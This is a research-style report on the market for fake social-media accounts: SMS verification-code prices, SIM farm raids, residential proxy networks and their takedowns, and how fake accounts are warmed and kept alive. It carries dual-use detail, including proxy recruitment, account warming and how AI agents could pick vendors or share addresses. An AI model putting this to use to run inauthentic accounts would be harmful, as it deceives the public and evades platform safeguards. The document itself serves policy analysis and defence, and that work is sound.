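Platforms limit how many accounts each phone number can open, so a vendor can sell a number only a few times, perhaps only once, for any one platform, but can still sell it for others. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, Anton Dek, the study's lead author, explains that vendors recover the cost of a SIM by selling verification codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many less popular ones. At worldwide average prices, one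 code each for WhatsApp, Telegram, Amazon, TikTok, LinkedIn, X and Instagram sells for a total of $2.45, of which WhatsApp and Telegram account for $1.91.

Companies that handle bulk texting for businesses sell virtual numbers by the thousand, but these often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a normal customer's, as is an eSIM, a subscription that the carrier loads onto a chip built into the phone. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another, mostly because of this difference between virtual and SIM-based numbers. To end up with 200 accounts, the contractor would need about 950 attempts at the lower rate and about 220 at the higher one.

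Other numbers are free to use through public websites, which display every text their shared numbers receive. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80 percent of these messages contained a one-time code. The number of messages linked to fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were still sending codes to these numbers.

### What the Cambridge index measures

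*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Dek, Roozenbeek and two colleagues, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The paper's analysis covers the twelve months to late July 2025.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index team identified 17 vendors and ranked them by visits to their websites in spring 2023. The largest drew 44 percent of the visits and the top three drew 75 percent, so the retail market was fairly concentrated. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team then chose vendors from the ten largest that published both prices and stock. Four of them supply data to the index at any one time, with others in reserve.

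The index weights each price by the number of codes on offer. If one vendor lists 9,000 codes at $0.10 and another lists 1,000 at $1.10, the average is $0.20. The index records advertised prices, which may differ from what customers pay for codes that work, and it omits operators who run their own SIMs. Dek says state actors often rely on such closed systems, though the team suspects that they outsource some of the work to smaller firms.

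| Country | Average price of a code, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules, both of which would make it harder to fill a rack with several thousand SIMs. Because the two countries share both features, comparing them with Britain can't show how much each one contributes. This matters to a government considering an identity rule, because expensive SIMs alone might produce much of the difference.

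The platform matters as well as the country. On 23 December 2025, according to index figures on the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025), a Malaysian number cost this much to use:

| Platform | Price of a code, Malaysia | Worldwide average in the study |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.42 | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.66 | $0.89 |
| TikTok | $0.13 | $0.11 |
| X | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Discord | $0.01 | not given |

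A vendor can sell the same SIM for all five platforms, so the cost of the card cannot explain why phone verification for WhatsApp costs 142 times as much as for Discord. Demand explains some of the gap, and the platforms' own checks probably do too.

### Prices before 61 elections

The researchers also looked for signs of political buyers by tracking prices and stock on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts. They found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

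Elections may raise demand for local phone numbers on WhatsApp and Telegram because accounts there are tied to visible numbers. A stranger with a foreign country code would stand out in a Port Ansel anglers' group chat, so an operator who wants to join needs a local number. Facebook users don't see one another's numbers, so an operator can buy verification codes wherever they are cheapest, and demand does not concentrate in the country that is voting.

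The price increases suggest influence operations but don't prove them, because a price does not identify the buyer. Fraudsters and marketers may also want more local accounts during a campaign, and vendors may raise prices because they expect customers. Supply could also have shrunk, for example if carriers became stricter about bulk SIM sales before a vote. Vendors publish their stock rather than their sales, which makes it hard to tell whether demand rose or supply fell.

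Platforms know the phone numbers behind the accounts they remove, so they could test this explanation by checking whether covert networks register more local numbers in the month before a vote. Even if the networks do, a 15 percent rise on a price of $1.02 is about 15 cents, which would not deter anyone.

### When Google stopped trusting some carriers

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), by researchers at Google and two American universities, used prices to see whether a platform's defences worked. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and studied another 300,000 that Google supplied. The study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), show how the market responded when Google changed its rules.

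Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified accounts. Accounts from email services that did not check a phone cost 10 to 100 times less, so the phone check added substantial expense. The price of Google accounts then fell by 30 to 40 percent after merchants found free internet telephone services that gave numbers to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. By combining services, merchants could get 25 accounts from one puzzle. Short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, probably supplied by people paid to receive verification codes, may also have contributed to the drop.

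In January 2014 Google blocked the internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level.

The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April. Bandwidth.com, the carrier that merchants had abused most, supplied the phone numbers for 12 percent of them, down from 80 percent in earlier purchases. Some merchants had moved to internet telephone services that the researchers had not seen before. Google had brought account prices back up to their level before the loophole, but no higher, and merchants were already looking for another loophole.

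Google had good reason not to block carriers outright. Only 41 percent of the accounts verified through Bandwidth.com were good, but 91 to 99 percent were good at each of the seven next most abused carriers. Blocking an Indian carrier would mostly have hurt its honest customers, whereas limiting each number to one account affected only those who shared a phone or wanted a second account.

### Raids in Latvia and New York, and a ban in Britain

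On 10 October 2025, police dismantled a SIM farm in Latvia in an operation called SIMCARTEL. They seized 1,200 devices containing 40,000 SIM cards and took over two websites that sold access to the numbers, according to the Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. The SIM farm offered numbers from more than 80 countries for use with more than 160 online services, and customers had used it to create about 50 million accounts. Police and prosecutors across Europe made seven arrests, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025).

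If each number was used to open one account on each of 160 services, 50 million accounts would have required at least 312,500 numbers, so 40,000 SIMs could not have been enough. *SIMCARTEL operation* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Europol's statement that police also seized hundreds of thousands of other SIM cards, and that accomplices had bought SIMs in almost 80 countries. The business evidently used up SIMs quickly and needed people abroad to keep buying more. That purchasing network probably takes longer to rebuild than a website, which is easy to replace.

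Investigators linked the service to more than 3,200 cases of fraud. They reported no influence operations among its customers, though a buyer of fake accounts for propaganda would have needed the same service.

Less than three weeks earlier, the US Secret Service had announced that it had seized more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at sites around New York, near the UN General Assembly. The agency emphasised anonymous threats against officials and the danger to mobile networks, and did not present the equipment as a source of fake accounts. Despite its size, the seizure is therefore weaker evidence about the market for verification codes.

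The UK's ban on SIM farms received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and took effect that autumn. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm. The proposal allowed exceptions for people who have a good reason or have done adequate checks, according to the Home Office's assessment, *Measures Impacting on Business*. According to the UK government, courts in England and Wales can fine offenders any amount, while Scottish and Northern Irish courts can impose at most £5,000. When the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that it had shared intelligence on suspected SIM farms with police, leading to eight arrests, according to Baldock (2026), *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*.

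The ban makes it riskier to run the equipment in Britain, but the Latvian farm shows that one building can hold SIMs from dozens of countries. A vendor could move British SIMs abroad and keep selling codes for them. Carriers are better placed to notice this, because they can see thousands of their numbers receiving verification texts and doing little else.

Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. Vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. The ban clearly displaced sales, but it did remove Russian numbers from the vendors' public lists.

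Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the index before and after any of these measures. The *Science* study ended before the raids, and the Malaysian prices from December 2025 show only that vendors were still selling codes ten weeks after SIMCARTEL. Researchers could use the index as a good test of the British ban if they compared British prices with those in similar countries over the same months. Otherwise they might mistake a worldwide price rise for an effect of the law.

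### Who pays when numbers cost more

Governments could make numbers more expensive or harder to buy, but the cost might fall mostly on ordinary customers. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose a phone number costs K, one number can verify m accounts on a platform, and each account has a further cost of c that operators cannot share. The cost per account is then:

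- K + c for someone who uses a separate number for each account
- K/m + c for someone who uses each number to its limit

If a number costs 40 cents, each account costs another 5 cents and the platform allows five accounts per number, an honest user with one account pays 45 cents, while an operator who registers five fake accounts on each number pays 13 cents per account. If the price of a number doubles, the honest user pays 40 cents more and the operator pays 8 cents more per account. If the platform instead allows only one account per number, the operator's cost per account rises from 13 to 45 cents and the honest user's cost does not change.

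Using the 2014 prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that an estimate that ignores the reuse of phone numbers overstates the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Their model covers reuse on one platform, but vendors depend on reusing numbers across many. A platform's limit on reuse cannot stop a vendor from selling the same number again for use elsewhere, and the vendor can spread any rise in SIM prices over all those sales.

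SIM registration, which requires buyers to prove who they are, may work better than raising prices because it also limits how many SIMs one person can collect unnoticed. But it relies on honest sellers. In India, police accuse a sales agent for several mobile carriers of using customers' biometric data to activate extra SIMs in their names (Singh, 2026, *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards*). Over about five years, he allegedly sold about 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming sites at around 100 rupees each. Police linked the 4,500 SIMs they seized to 251 complaints in 26 states.

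The group also charged about 250 rupees, or roughly $3, for a WhatsApp code. *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026) reports that a month later, Mumbai police seized 669 SIMs and 100 handsets from a group that allegedly supplied WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad. *13 डॉलर में बेचते थे व्हाट्सएप ओटीपी* (Amar Ujala, 2026) reports that this second group charged $13 a code. Some buyers will evidently pay many times the index's average of about $1. Fraudsters who expect to steal thousands can absorb these prices more easily than a contractor who earns nothing from each comment about a port.

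Registration also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner may need a number that nobody can trace to them, and a refugee may lack the documents a shop demands. A registration rule would do little to protect Port Ansel's Facebook groups, because the contractor could use foreign numbers. It would do more to protect the WhatsApp groups, where residents can see a number's country code. Governments that already require registration can reduce abuse by limiting how many SIMs each sales agent may activate without review, which doesn't require more documents from customers.

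Platforms have less intrusive options because they can decide which numbers to trust without asking for a name. They could treat virtual numbers as weak evidence, let each suspicious number open only one account, and offer another way to verify to people the check wrongly rejects. Google's *Verify your account* suggests that users whose number is refused borrow one from a relative or friend, which is little help to someone whose family already shares one phone.

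Platforms could also ask some accounts for a second verification code several weeks after they open. In the 2014 study, people who created abusive accounts typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A second check would force a vendor to keep each SIM working and tie up space in its machines. Honest people also change numbers, so a platform should apply the check only to accounts that are already suspicious and let their owners confirm their identity another way.

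The Cambridge team suggests that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, as X has begun to do. On Facebook, such labels would limit the contractor's freedom to use numbers from any country. However, many vendors already sell ways around these labels, and exiles may not want strangers to know where they are.

### Agents, email sign-up and eSIMs

AI agents can't issue phone numbers. They can order a code, enter it and try again if it fails, but ordinary scripts can already order numbers in bulk through vendors' programming interfaces. An agent is more useful for comparing vendors. After a few dozen sign-ups, it could notice that one vendor's numbers work 21 percent of the time and another's 90 percent, and switch to the better vendor.

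Phone numbers would become a tighter limit if AI agents raised demand faster than vendors could buy SIMs. This has not happened at the index's prices. Vendors list millions of codes for Britain, the United States, Brazil and Canada, and 200 British codes at the average price would cost the Port Ansel contractor about $20.

Some platforms let people sign up with an email address instead of a phone number. Many services also accept a Google or Apple login, so someone with one phone-verified account can use it to open several others. Trend Micro warns that this makes a single verification code more valuable to someone creating accounts in bulk. Platforms could partly address this by trusting new Google accounts less than ones that are years old.

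A carrier still has to issue the number for an eSIM, so eSIMs don't get around phone verification. They do remove the need to buy plastic cards, ship them across borders and load them into machines, which was much of the labour behind the Latvian farm. An agent could do the remaining work of ordering and activating the subscriptions. The main limit would then be whether carriers and their online resellers notice one customer ordering hundreds.

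Phone numbers work best as a barrier on messaging apps, where an operator needs a local number, and on platforms that accept only numbers from ordinary carriers. Elsewhere they are a small expense, but Dek notes that some platforms may ban the IP address behind a failed registration. An agent trying a batch of bad numbers could therefore also use up the IP addresses that make its fake residents look local.

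## Residential proxies

A phone number gets the Port Ansel contractor past registration, but the platform also sees an IP address whenever one of the contractor's 200 accounts connects. The address shows which company's network the connection comes from and roughly where it is. Hosting companies hold known ranges of addresses for the servers in their data centres, and very few real residents browse Facebook from a server, so platforms can distrust or block those ranges with little effect on ordinary users. Blocking a home internet provider's range would lock out thousands of genuine customers, so platforms hesitate to do it. Residential proxies let an operator borrow these home addresses.

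### How a television becomes an exit node

If the contractor wants an invented resident to appear to be at home near Port Ansel, its software sends a request to a proxy company's gateway and specifies the area. The company's servers forward the request to an exit node, which is a device in a home there, such as a television. The device opens the page and sends the result back by the same route. The platform sees only the household's IP address, and the household usually notices nothing.

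Home routers normally refuse connections that start outside the home network, so the device has to contact the proxy company first. According to The Hacker News (2026), devices running software from IPIDEA, a Chinese service, asked a first-tier server for a list of second-tier servers, then repeatedly checked in with those for traffic to relay. Google counted about 7,400 second-tier servers.

Proxy companies recruit devices in several ways. Some pay app developers to include a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. The app still works normally, but it also relays strangers' traffic. Other companies offer people money for their "unused bandwidth" or give them a free VPN. Some cheap Android TV boxes are sold with the software already installed, which gives owners the least chance to object. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Spur, a company that tracks proxies, found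 proxy code in 42 percent of the apps available for LG televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's.

Some device owners have agreed to share their bandwidth, at least on paper. Maynard Koch, a network researcher at the Technical University of Dresden, says in iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* that some free VPNs mention bandwidth sharing in their terms of service, which lets providers call their proxies ethically sourced. Other owners plainly never agreed. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports that about 20 percent of exit nodes were also contacting servers that researchers use to catch traffic from infected machines.

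The company that sells an address often did not recruit the device behind it. Lumen, an American network operator whose researchers track these services, found that most large providers run their own pool of devices and resell access to other providers' pools. In this way, a company with 500,000 devices can sell access to five million. Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* counted at least 56 new proxy sellers between the start of 2025 and March 2026, but estimates that the market supports only 10 to 15 companies with their own residential networks. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that 46 percent of residential proxy addresses appear with several providers at once.

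### The actions against IPIDEA and NetNut

On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had taken legal action to remove dozens of domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and route traffic. IPIDEA's own website, which had advertised 6.1 million addresses updated daily, also went offline. IPIDEA's operators ran four SDKs and at least 13 brands, including 922 Proxy and Luna Proxy. Google set Play Protect, Android's built-in security system, to remove apps containing IPIDEA's code from certified devices and block new installations.

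In one week that January, Google had seen more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026), Google said the action had cut the number of devices available to the operators by millions. An IPIDEA spokesperson admitted that the company had advertised on hacker forums but said it opposed illegal use.

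The second action, on 2 July 2026, targeted NetNut, a subsidiary of Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Two weeks earlier, three security firms had linked NetNut to Popa, a network of at least two million hijacked devices. The FBI seized hundreds of domains with help from Google, Lumen and others. Google also disabled the accounts NetNut used to control devices and extended Play Protect's blocking to NetNut's SDKs. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), 316 clusters of malicious activity used suspected NetNut addresses in one week in June.

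Alarum disputes the allegations (Karatas, 2026, *NetNut Takedown*), though its lawyer promised to cooperate with investigators. Its shares lost about two-thirds of their value within a week.

### What happened to the pools

| Service | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NSOCKS, disrupted by Lumen in 2024 | Lost much of its own pool of hijacked devices | Struggled for six months, during which it began reselling addresses from services such as NetNut and IPIDEA; its own pool is running again |
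| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Traffic fell by about 33 percent and the device pool by 25 percent | Passed its earlier size in early July |
| ASOCKS, disrupted by Dutch police | Its own pool of 100,000 to 200,000 devices went down and has not returned | Turned to other providers' pools and had almost no downtime |
| NetNut, July 2026 | Addresses seen per hour fell by 99.9 percent in about 60 hours | 79 percent of its most recently seen addresses appeared on other networks within 14 days |

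Lumen supplied the data in the first three rows. Its researchers told CyberScoop (*Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*) that IPIDEA was back to nearly half strength within hours, the fastest recovery they had seen. It then ran at a reduced size for months while its operators built new control servers, and they had moved its devices to them by mid-May. By July, IPIDEA had about ten million addresses a day. Google's action therefore reduced IPIDEA's capacity for roughly five months, much longer than the six-week effect of the booter seizures.

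The NetNut figures come from Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown*. The firm monitors proxy networks by sending requests through them and recording the addresses they exit from. It had seen 33 million addresses on NetNut in the 30 days before the network went offline on 4 July, and it found about half of them on other networks over the next 14 days.

That result is hard to interpret alone, because internet providers constantly reassign home addresses and devices go offline. Layer3 Intel therefore repeated the exercise with a cut-off of 4 June, before any action against NetNut. Among addresses seen on NetNut in the two days before each cut-off, 86 percent turned up elsewhere in the June test and 79 percent after the takedown. At the June rates, about 17.96 million of the July addresses would have reappeared, but only 16.90 million did. The takedown therefore removed about 1.06 million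 addresses from the wider market, or 3 percent of those NetNut had recently used.

Google's claim that it took millions of devices from NetNut can still be true, because Google was describing one seller's loss and Layer3 Intel estimated the combined loss of all sellers. The estimate is limited because it counts addresses rather than devices, and its single comparison month cannot show how much the reappearance rate normally varies. Layer3 Intel also argues that Google chose its targets to protect its search results from automated copying, but the evidence for that motive is circumstantial. The overlap between networks doesn't depend on the motive, and IPinfo found similar overlap among IPIDEA's competitors.

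Customers also moved to other providers. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity that NetNut became significantly more popular after the action against IPIDEA. When NetNut fell too, Bright Data, the largest provider, advertised itself as an alternative. Layer3 Intel could still reach 28 percent of NetNut's final-month addresses through Bright Data. This does not prove that Bright Data bought them from NetNut or hijacked anything, because one device may carry several companies' software.

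Evidence on prices is thinner. Proxyway found that residential proxy rates fell by up to 75 percent between 2023 and 2025. By March and April 2026, after the IPIDEA action, rates had stabilised at the larger companies, several of which had ended long-running discounts of 40 to 50 percent. Grey-market sellers still charged $0.30 per gigabyte or less. Reduced competition may have helped the larger companies raise prices, as may growing demand from AI firms, but the survey can't separate the two effects. No published price series appears to cover the months since NetNut's fall.

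### Do shared pools spread the damage or speed recovery?

There is some evidence that one takedown might hurt many brands if they all depend on the same devices. Jaguar, another Chinese-run network, lost many devices between February and May 2026, probably because the IPIDEA action disrupted how Jaguar spread its software, Lumen thinks. Popa shrank by about 15 percent when IPIDEA went down and never fully recovered.

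Kookeey, a Chinese service with links to IPIDEA, lost nothing. Lumen believes that IPIDEA's connections to at least four large services, including Kookeey, helped it recover by giving it other companies' devices to sell. ASOCKS is an even clearer case, because police destroyed its own pool and its customers barely noticed. After January, Google also saw damaged operators buy capacity from competitors and become resellers.

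These findings are consistent if a takedown's effect depends on what the companies share. Damage seems to spread between networks that recruit devices through the same channels, while a company with resale agreements can keep serving customers from other pools. On the evidence so far, resale has mattered more. Taking down several connected providers in the same week would test this properly, and Google says it must expand its efforts in that direction. The five months between its two large actions gave the market time to adjust.

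Disrupting a proxy network can help some victims even if the network partly recovers. Kimwolf, a criminal network that spread through badly secured proxy services, broke up into more than 20 smaller ones after a disruption. Nokia reports that the median attack from these successors used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands, although the number of attacks did not fall. The smaller size matters to victims of denial-of-service attacks, but it would make no difference to the Port Ansel contractor, who needs a few hundred addresses at most.

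### How much influence operations depend on them

Google has not said how many of the threat groups in either of its counts were trying to sway public opinion. The Hacker News lists information operations among the motives of the 550 groups, but the activities Google described were breaking into companies' systems and trying to guess passwords. Google's account of NetNut mentions criminals and spies.

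The evidence linking residential proxies to influence operations comes mostly from individual cases. Five of the nine networks in Meta's August case studies used proxies to conceal themselves, three of them run from Iran and two from Russia. One of the Russian networks, which targeted countries including Ukraine and Moldova, also registered its accounts with phone numbers from the places where its fake personas supposedly lived. The Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan used separate operators and devices for each of its brands.

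Meta does not describe any of these proxies as residential. The Iranian accounts that posed as Americans connected only through "proxy or hosting" addresses in the United States and Canada, so some may have run through ordinary data centres. They still gained a sizeable following before Meta acted. For some operations, an address in the right country may be enough, even if it isn't residential. Meta removed all five networks despite the proxies.

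Platforms could settle much of this by comparing the login IP addresses of accounts they remove with the lists of exit nodes that companies such as Spur and IPinfo maintain. The comparison would show how many covert accounts used home IP addresses. If residential proxies matter, some of those accounts should also have stopped posting or changed networks in the days after 28 January and 2 July. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

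### Four ways to intervene

Seizing domains and control servers works quickly and protects the households whose connections strangers were using. But operators adapt. About a month after the IPIDEA action, G3Proxy moved all its control servers, most of which had been in the United States, to Chinese networks. Lumen also describes a network run by a publicly traded Chinese marketing company that still keeps almost all its servers in the United States, where a court could reach them. Such a company has more to lose than an anonymous criminal, as Alarum's share price shows. NetNut's customers included AI companies and online retailers, so a seizure also cuts off lawful business.

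App-store rules would reduce the supply of residential addresses to many proxy brands at once. Google has already tightened its requirements for Android apps, and Proxyway reports that this made the addresses harder to obtain. LG and Samsung control their own television app stores and could do the same. A total ban would end schemes whose members knowingly sell spare bandwidth, and developers of free apps would lose income. A better rule would require a separate screen where users consent to strangers using their connection, a simple way to switch this off, and records that an auditor can check. Internet providers could still object, since their contracts often forbid customers to resell access.

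App stores cannot police devices that bypass them. Most unbranded TV boxes on the big shopping sites either come with proxy software or require users to install it, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and they run unofficial versions of Android that Play Protect does not cover. Regulators could make importers and online marketplaces responsible for selling only devices with verified software and a stated period of security updates. Some cheap products would disappear or cost more. If the duty falls on sellers, owners who install their own software need not be affected. The benefits would come slowly, because infected boxes stay in use for years. Meanwhile, internet providers could block known control servers and warn customers whose devices contact them.

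Proxy sellers would be responsible for checking customers. Some now verify a customer's identity before letting it choose addresses from a particular internet provider. Bright Data also advertises that its customers are verified, but vendors' address pools overlap, so a customer it rejects could reach many of the same homes through another vendor. It would work better to require the 10 to 15 companies with their own networks to check their resellers and cut off any that sell to anonymous buyers. Western regulators would still have little power over Chinese operators, which run about half of the malicious networks Lumen tracks.

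Any such check needs to let honest customers keep using residential proxies. Retailers use them to compare prices and monitor competitors' stock. Investigators need them because operations such as Doppelganger show their articles only to visitors from the target country. Layer3 Intel could measure NetNut's collapse only because it was sending traffic through the network. Verifying these customers privately would burden them less than refusing them service.

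Of the four, app-store and device rules look most useful because they shrink the supply all the brands share. Seizures are worthwhile when they can hit several linked companies, or when a few months of disruption would cover an election.

Platforms can also treat known proxy addresses with more suspicion. Layer3 Intel reports that Google Search has begun to show a puzzle to visitors from such addresses if their browser has no history. But the household shares the address with the proxy's users, so its members may have to solve puzzles or be blocked because of traffic they know nothing about. Cloudflare, which helps websites detect automated visitors, says the address is only one of many signals it uses, and some methods of catching fake accounts don't use the address at all.

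### AI companies as customers, and agents as users

The residential proxy market that would serve the Port Ansel contractor grew largely to serve other customers. AI developers copy large amounts of web text to train their models and to answer questions with current information. Many websites block known corporate and data-centre addresses, so some developers route their collection traffic through home internet connections instead. Bright Data said in November 2025 that AI was helping its revenue grow by 50 percent a year. AI companies became NetNut's largest group of users, and six customers across all groups supplied half of its roughly $40 million revenue in 2025.

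Prices fell steeply until 2025 even though demand grew. Brundage attributes much of the fall to networks such as IPIDEA that recruited devices without consent. Spur told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it had seen 250 million different proxy addresses in 90 days. Influence operators are probably minor customers, but they benefit from a supply that much larger buyers helped to pay for. If AI companies refused to buy from sellers who could not prove consent, the worst suppliers would lose some of their income. Licensed access to websites would reduce demand more broadly but would take years to spread.

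Each account that an AI agent runs still needs a plausible address. Suppose an account loads 20 megabytes a day, enough for some pages and photos but little video. It would use 0.6 gigabytes a month. At the median prices in Proxyway's survey, $3.00 per gigabyte for 50 gigabytes and $2.25 for 500, the bills would look roughly like this:

| Accounts | Traffic per month | At survey prices | At a grey-market price of $0.30 |
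|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 GB | $360 | $36 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 GB | $13,500 | $1,800 |

Proxy costs rise almost in proportion to the number of accounts and recur every month, unlike the price of a verification code. They are still far below the wages of the people once needed to run 10,000 accounts. Supply is not an obstacle, since Lumen sees nearly 20 million hijacked addresses a day, and 10,000 accounts with one address each would use about 0.05% of them. Agents remove the need to hire staff, and an operator can buy the extra proxy capacity in minutes.

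A local campaign has fewer proxy addresses to choose from. IPIDEA advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand, but Synthient counted only 190,052 addresses there from all providers in a week, or about one for every 174 of the two countries' 33 million residents. At that ratio, if Port Ansel had 20,000 residents, it would have about 115 proxy addresses, fewer than the contractor's 200 accounts. An agent can't add homes to the town, but it could let several accounts share an address, as families do, or use addresses elsewhere in the region. In the second case, a platform could notice that many of the terminal's loudest opponents never seem to connect from Port Ansel. That would be only a hint, because location estimates for home and mobile connections are often wrong by a town or two.

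## Creating and keeping fake accounts

The Port Ansel contractor can open an account with a phone number and a plausible home address, but the platform may suspend it an hour or a year later. Each suspension forces the contractor to start again.

### Sign-up and afterwards

Besides sending a phone code, a platform may ask a new user to confirm an email address or solve a CAPTCHA. It can also see which device and browser the person uses and how quickly they fill in the form. Devices are hard to disguise at scale. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that lured Americans into gift-card fraud. The operators claimed to be in many countries, but a large share of the accounts connected from the same few devices, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria.

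After sign-up, a fake account has to keep looking as if it belongs to one ordinary person, and warming gives it a history of activity. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes an X account that reposted technology news in 2011 and suddenly became active again in April 2024 to push Chinese narratives. Sellers prize such old accounts because a platform may suspend a new account on weak signs of misbehaviour but requires stronger evidence against an old one, which probably belongs to a real customer.

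Operators must also avoid visible links between their fake accounts. A Russian network that Meta removed before Hungary's 2026 election had prepared some of its Pages months ahead by posting genuine news, then renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. Each Page had a credible history, but the simultaneous renaming was a sign that one group controlled them.

### Why survival matters more than the sign-up price

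The cost of a fake account depends on how long it works:

cost per active day = (sign-up cost + warming cost) ÷ active days + daily running cost

Suppose sign-up costs 30 cents per account, a little more than an American verification code. At the proxy prices and traffic assumed earlier, each account's home internet traffic costs 6 cents a day, so a month of warming costs $1.80. The contractor wants 200 accounts active for the 60 days before the council's vote.

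| | Accounts survive 60 active days | Accounts survive 3 active days |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | 200 | 4,000 |
| Cost per active day | 9.5 cents | 76 cents |
| Cost per active day if the sign-up price doubles | 10 cents | 86 cents |
| Total cost at the original price | $1,140 | $9,120 |

Doubling the sign-up price adds about 5 percent to the cost of long-lived accounts. Cutting their active life from 60 days to three multiplies the cost by eight. It also forces the contractor to keep about 2,000 replacement accounts warming up at any time, instead of 100, and the platform can look for those too.

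A shipping company could still afford $9,120. The greater loss is the standing an account has built up in a residents' group, which the contractor can't transfer to a replacement account.

### The 2013 study of account sellers

The most detailed evidence on how this trade responds to a crackdown comes from Twitter, now X. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The accounts cost a median of 4 cents each, and the researchers spent just over $5,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013). Sellers filled 70 percent of orders within a day, and none of the sellers they followed for long raised its price by more than 3 cents.

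The study shows what each sign-up check added:

- **Email confirmation** raised the average price from $30 to $47 per thousand accounts. The increase was modest because sellers could buy webmail addresses in bulk.
- **CAPTCHA puzzles** stopped 92 percent of the sellers' attempts when Twitter required one. The sellers kept trying and still registered thousands of accounts.
- **Phone verification**, which Twitter did not require, had the largest effect. Phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts cost up to 150 times as much as an unverified Twitter account.

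Sellers had typically held an account for 31 days before selling it, and one seller's stock had a median age of 323 days. Twitter's defences mostly reacted to abuse, such as a burst of spam links, so they missed dormant accounts. Twitter eventually suspended only 8 percent of the dormant accounts in the sample, and 5 percent of those from sellers with their own websites, who took more care to keep accounts separate.

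Thomas and colleagues then studied how the sellers registered accounts. The sellers' software generated names in recognisable patterns, skipped steps that new users normally take and sometimes completed the form in under a second. The researchers searched a year of registrations for these signs and found several million suspect accounts. Twitter suspended them in the spring of 2013, removing an estimated 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. Few genuine users were affected. Only 0.08 percent of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged 93 percent of those appeals to be fraudulent too.

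The researchers immediately bought 14,067 more accounts from the ten sellers with the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90 percent of them. (IntelEye, the Israeli firm that bought accounts in 2026, reported that the same proportion were unusable.) One large seller said it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, of which 54 percent were already suspended.

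List prices barely moved, but the price of a working account rose. If sellers replaced none of the dead accounts, a buyer paying 4 cents per account would have spent 40 cents per working account just after the suspension and about 9 cents two weeks later. Sellers recovered much of their ability to deliver in those two weeks, faster than booter attacks returned after the police seizures. They could not replace older accounts as quickly, because accounts registered after the suspension were at most two weeks old by then and many of the lost ones were months old.

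The study ended before the market had fully recovered, so it doesn't show how long the remaining damage lasted. It does suggest that a single purge is less effective than running the same test on every new registration, which the researchers were working with Twitter to do. But they had designed their method for old registrations, whose makers could no longer adapt. Sellers facing a permanent filter would have changed their software, as several did at least twice during the ten months.

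### The bot farm that relied on two domains

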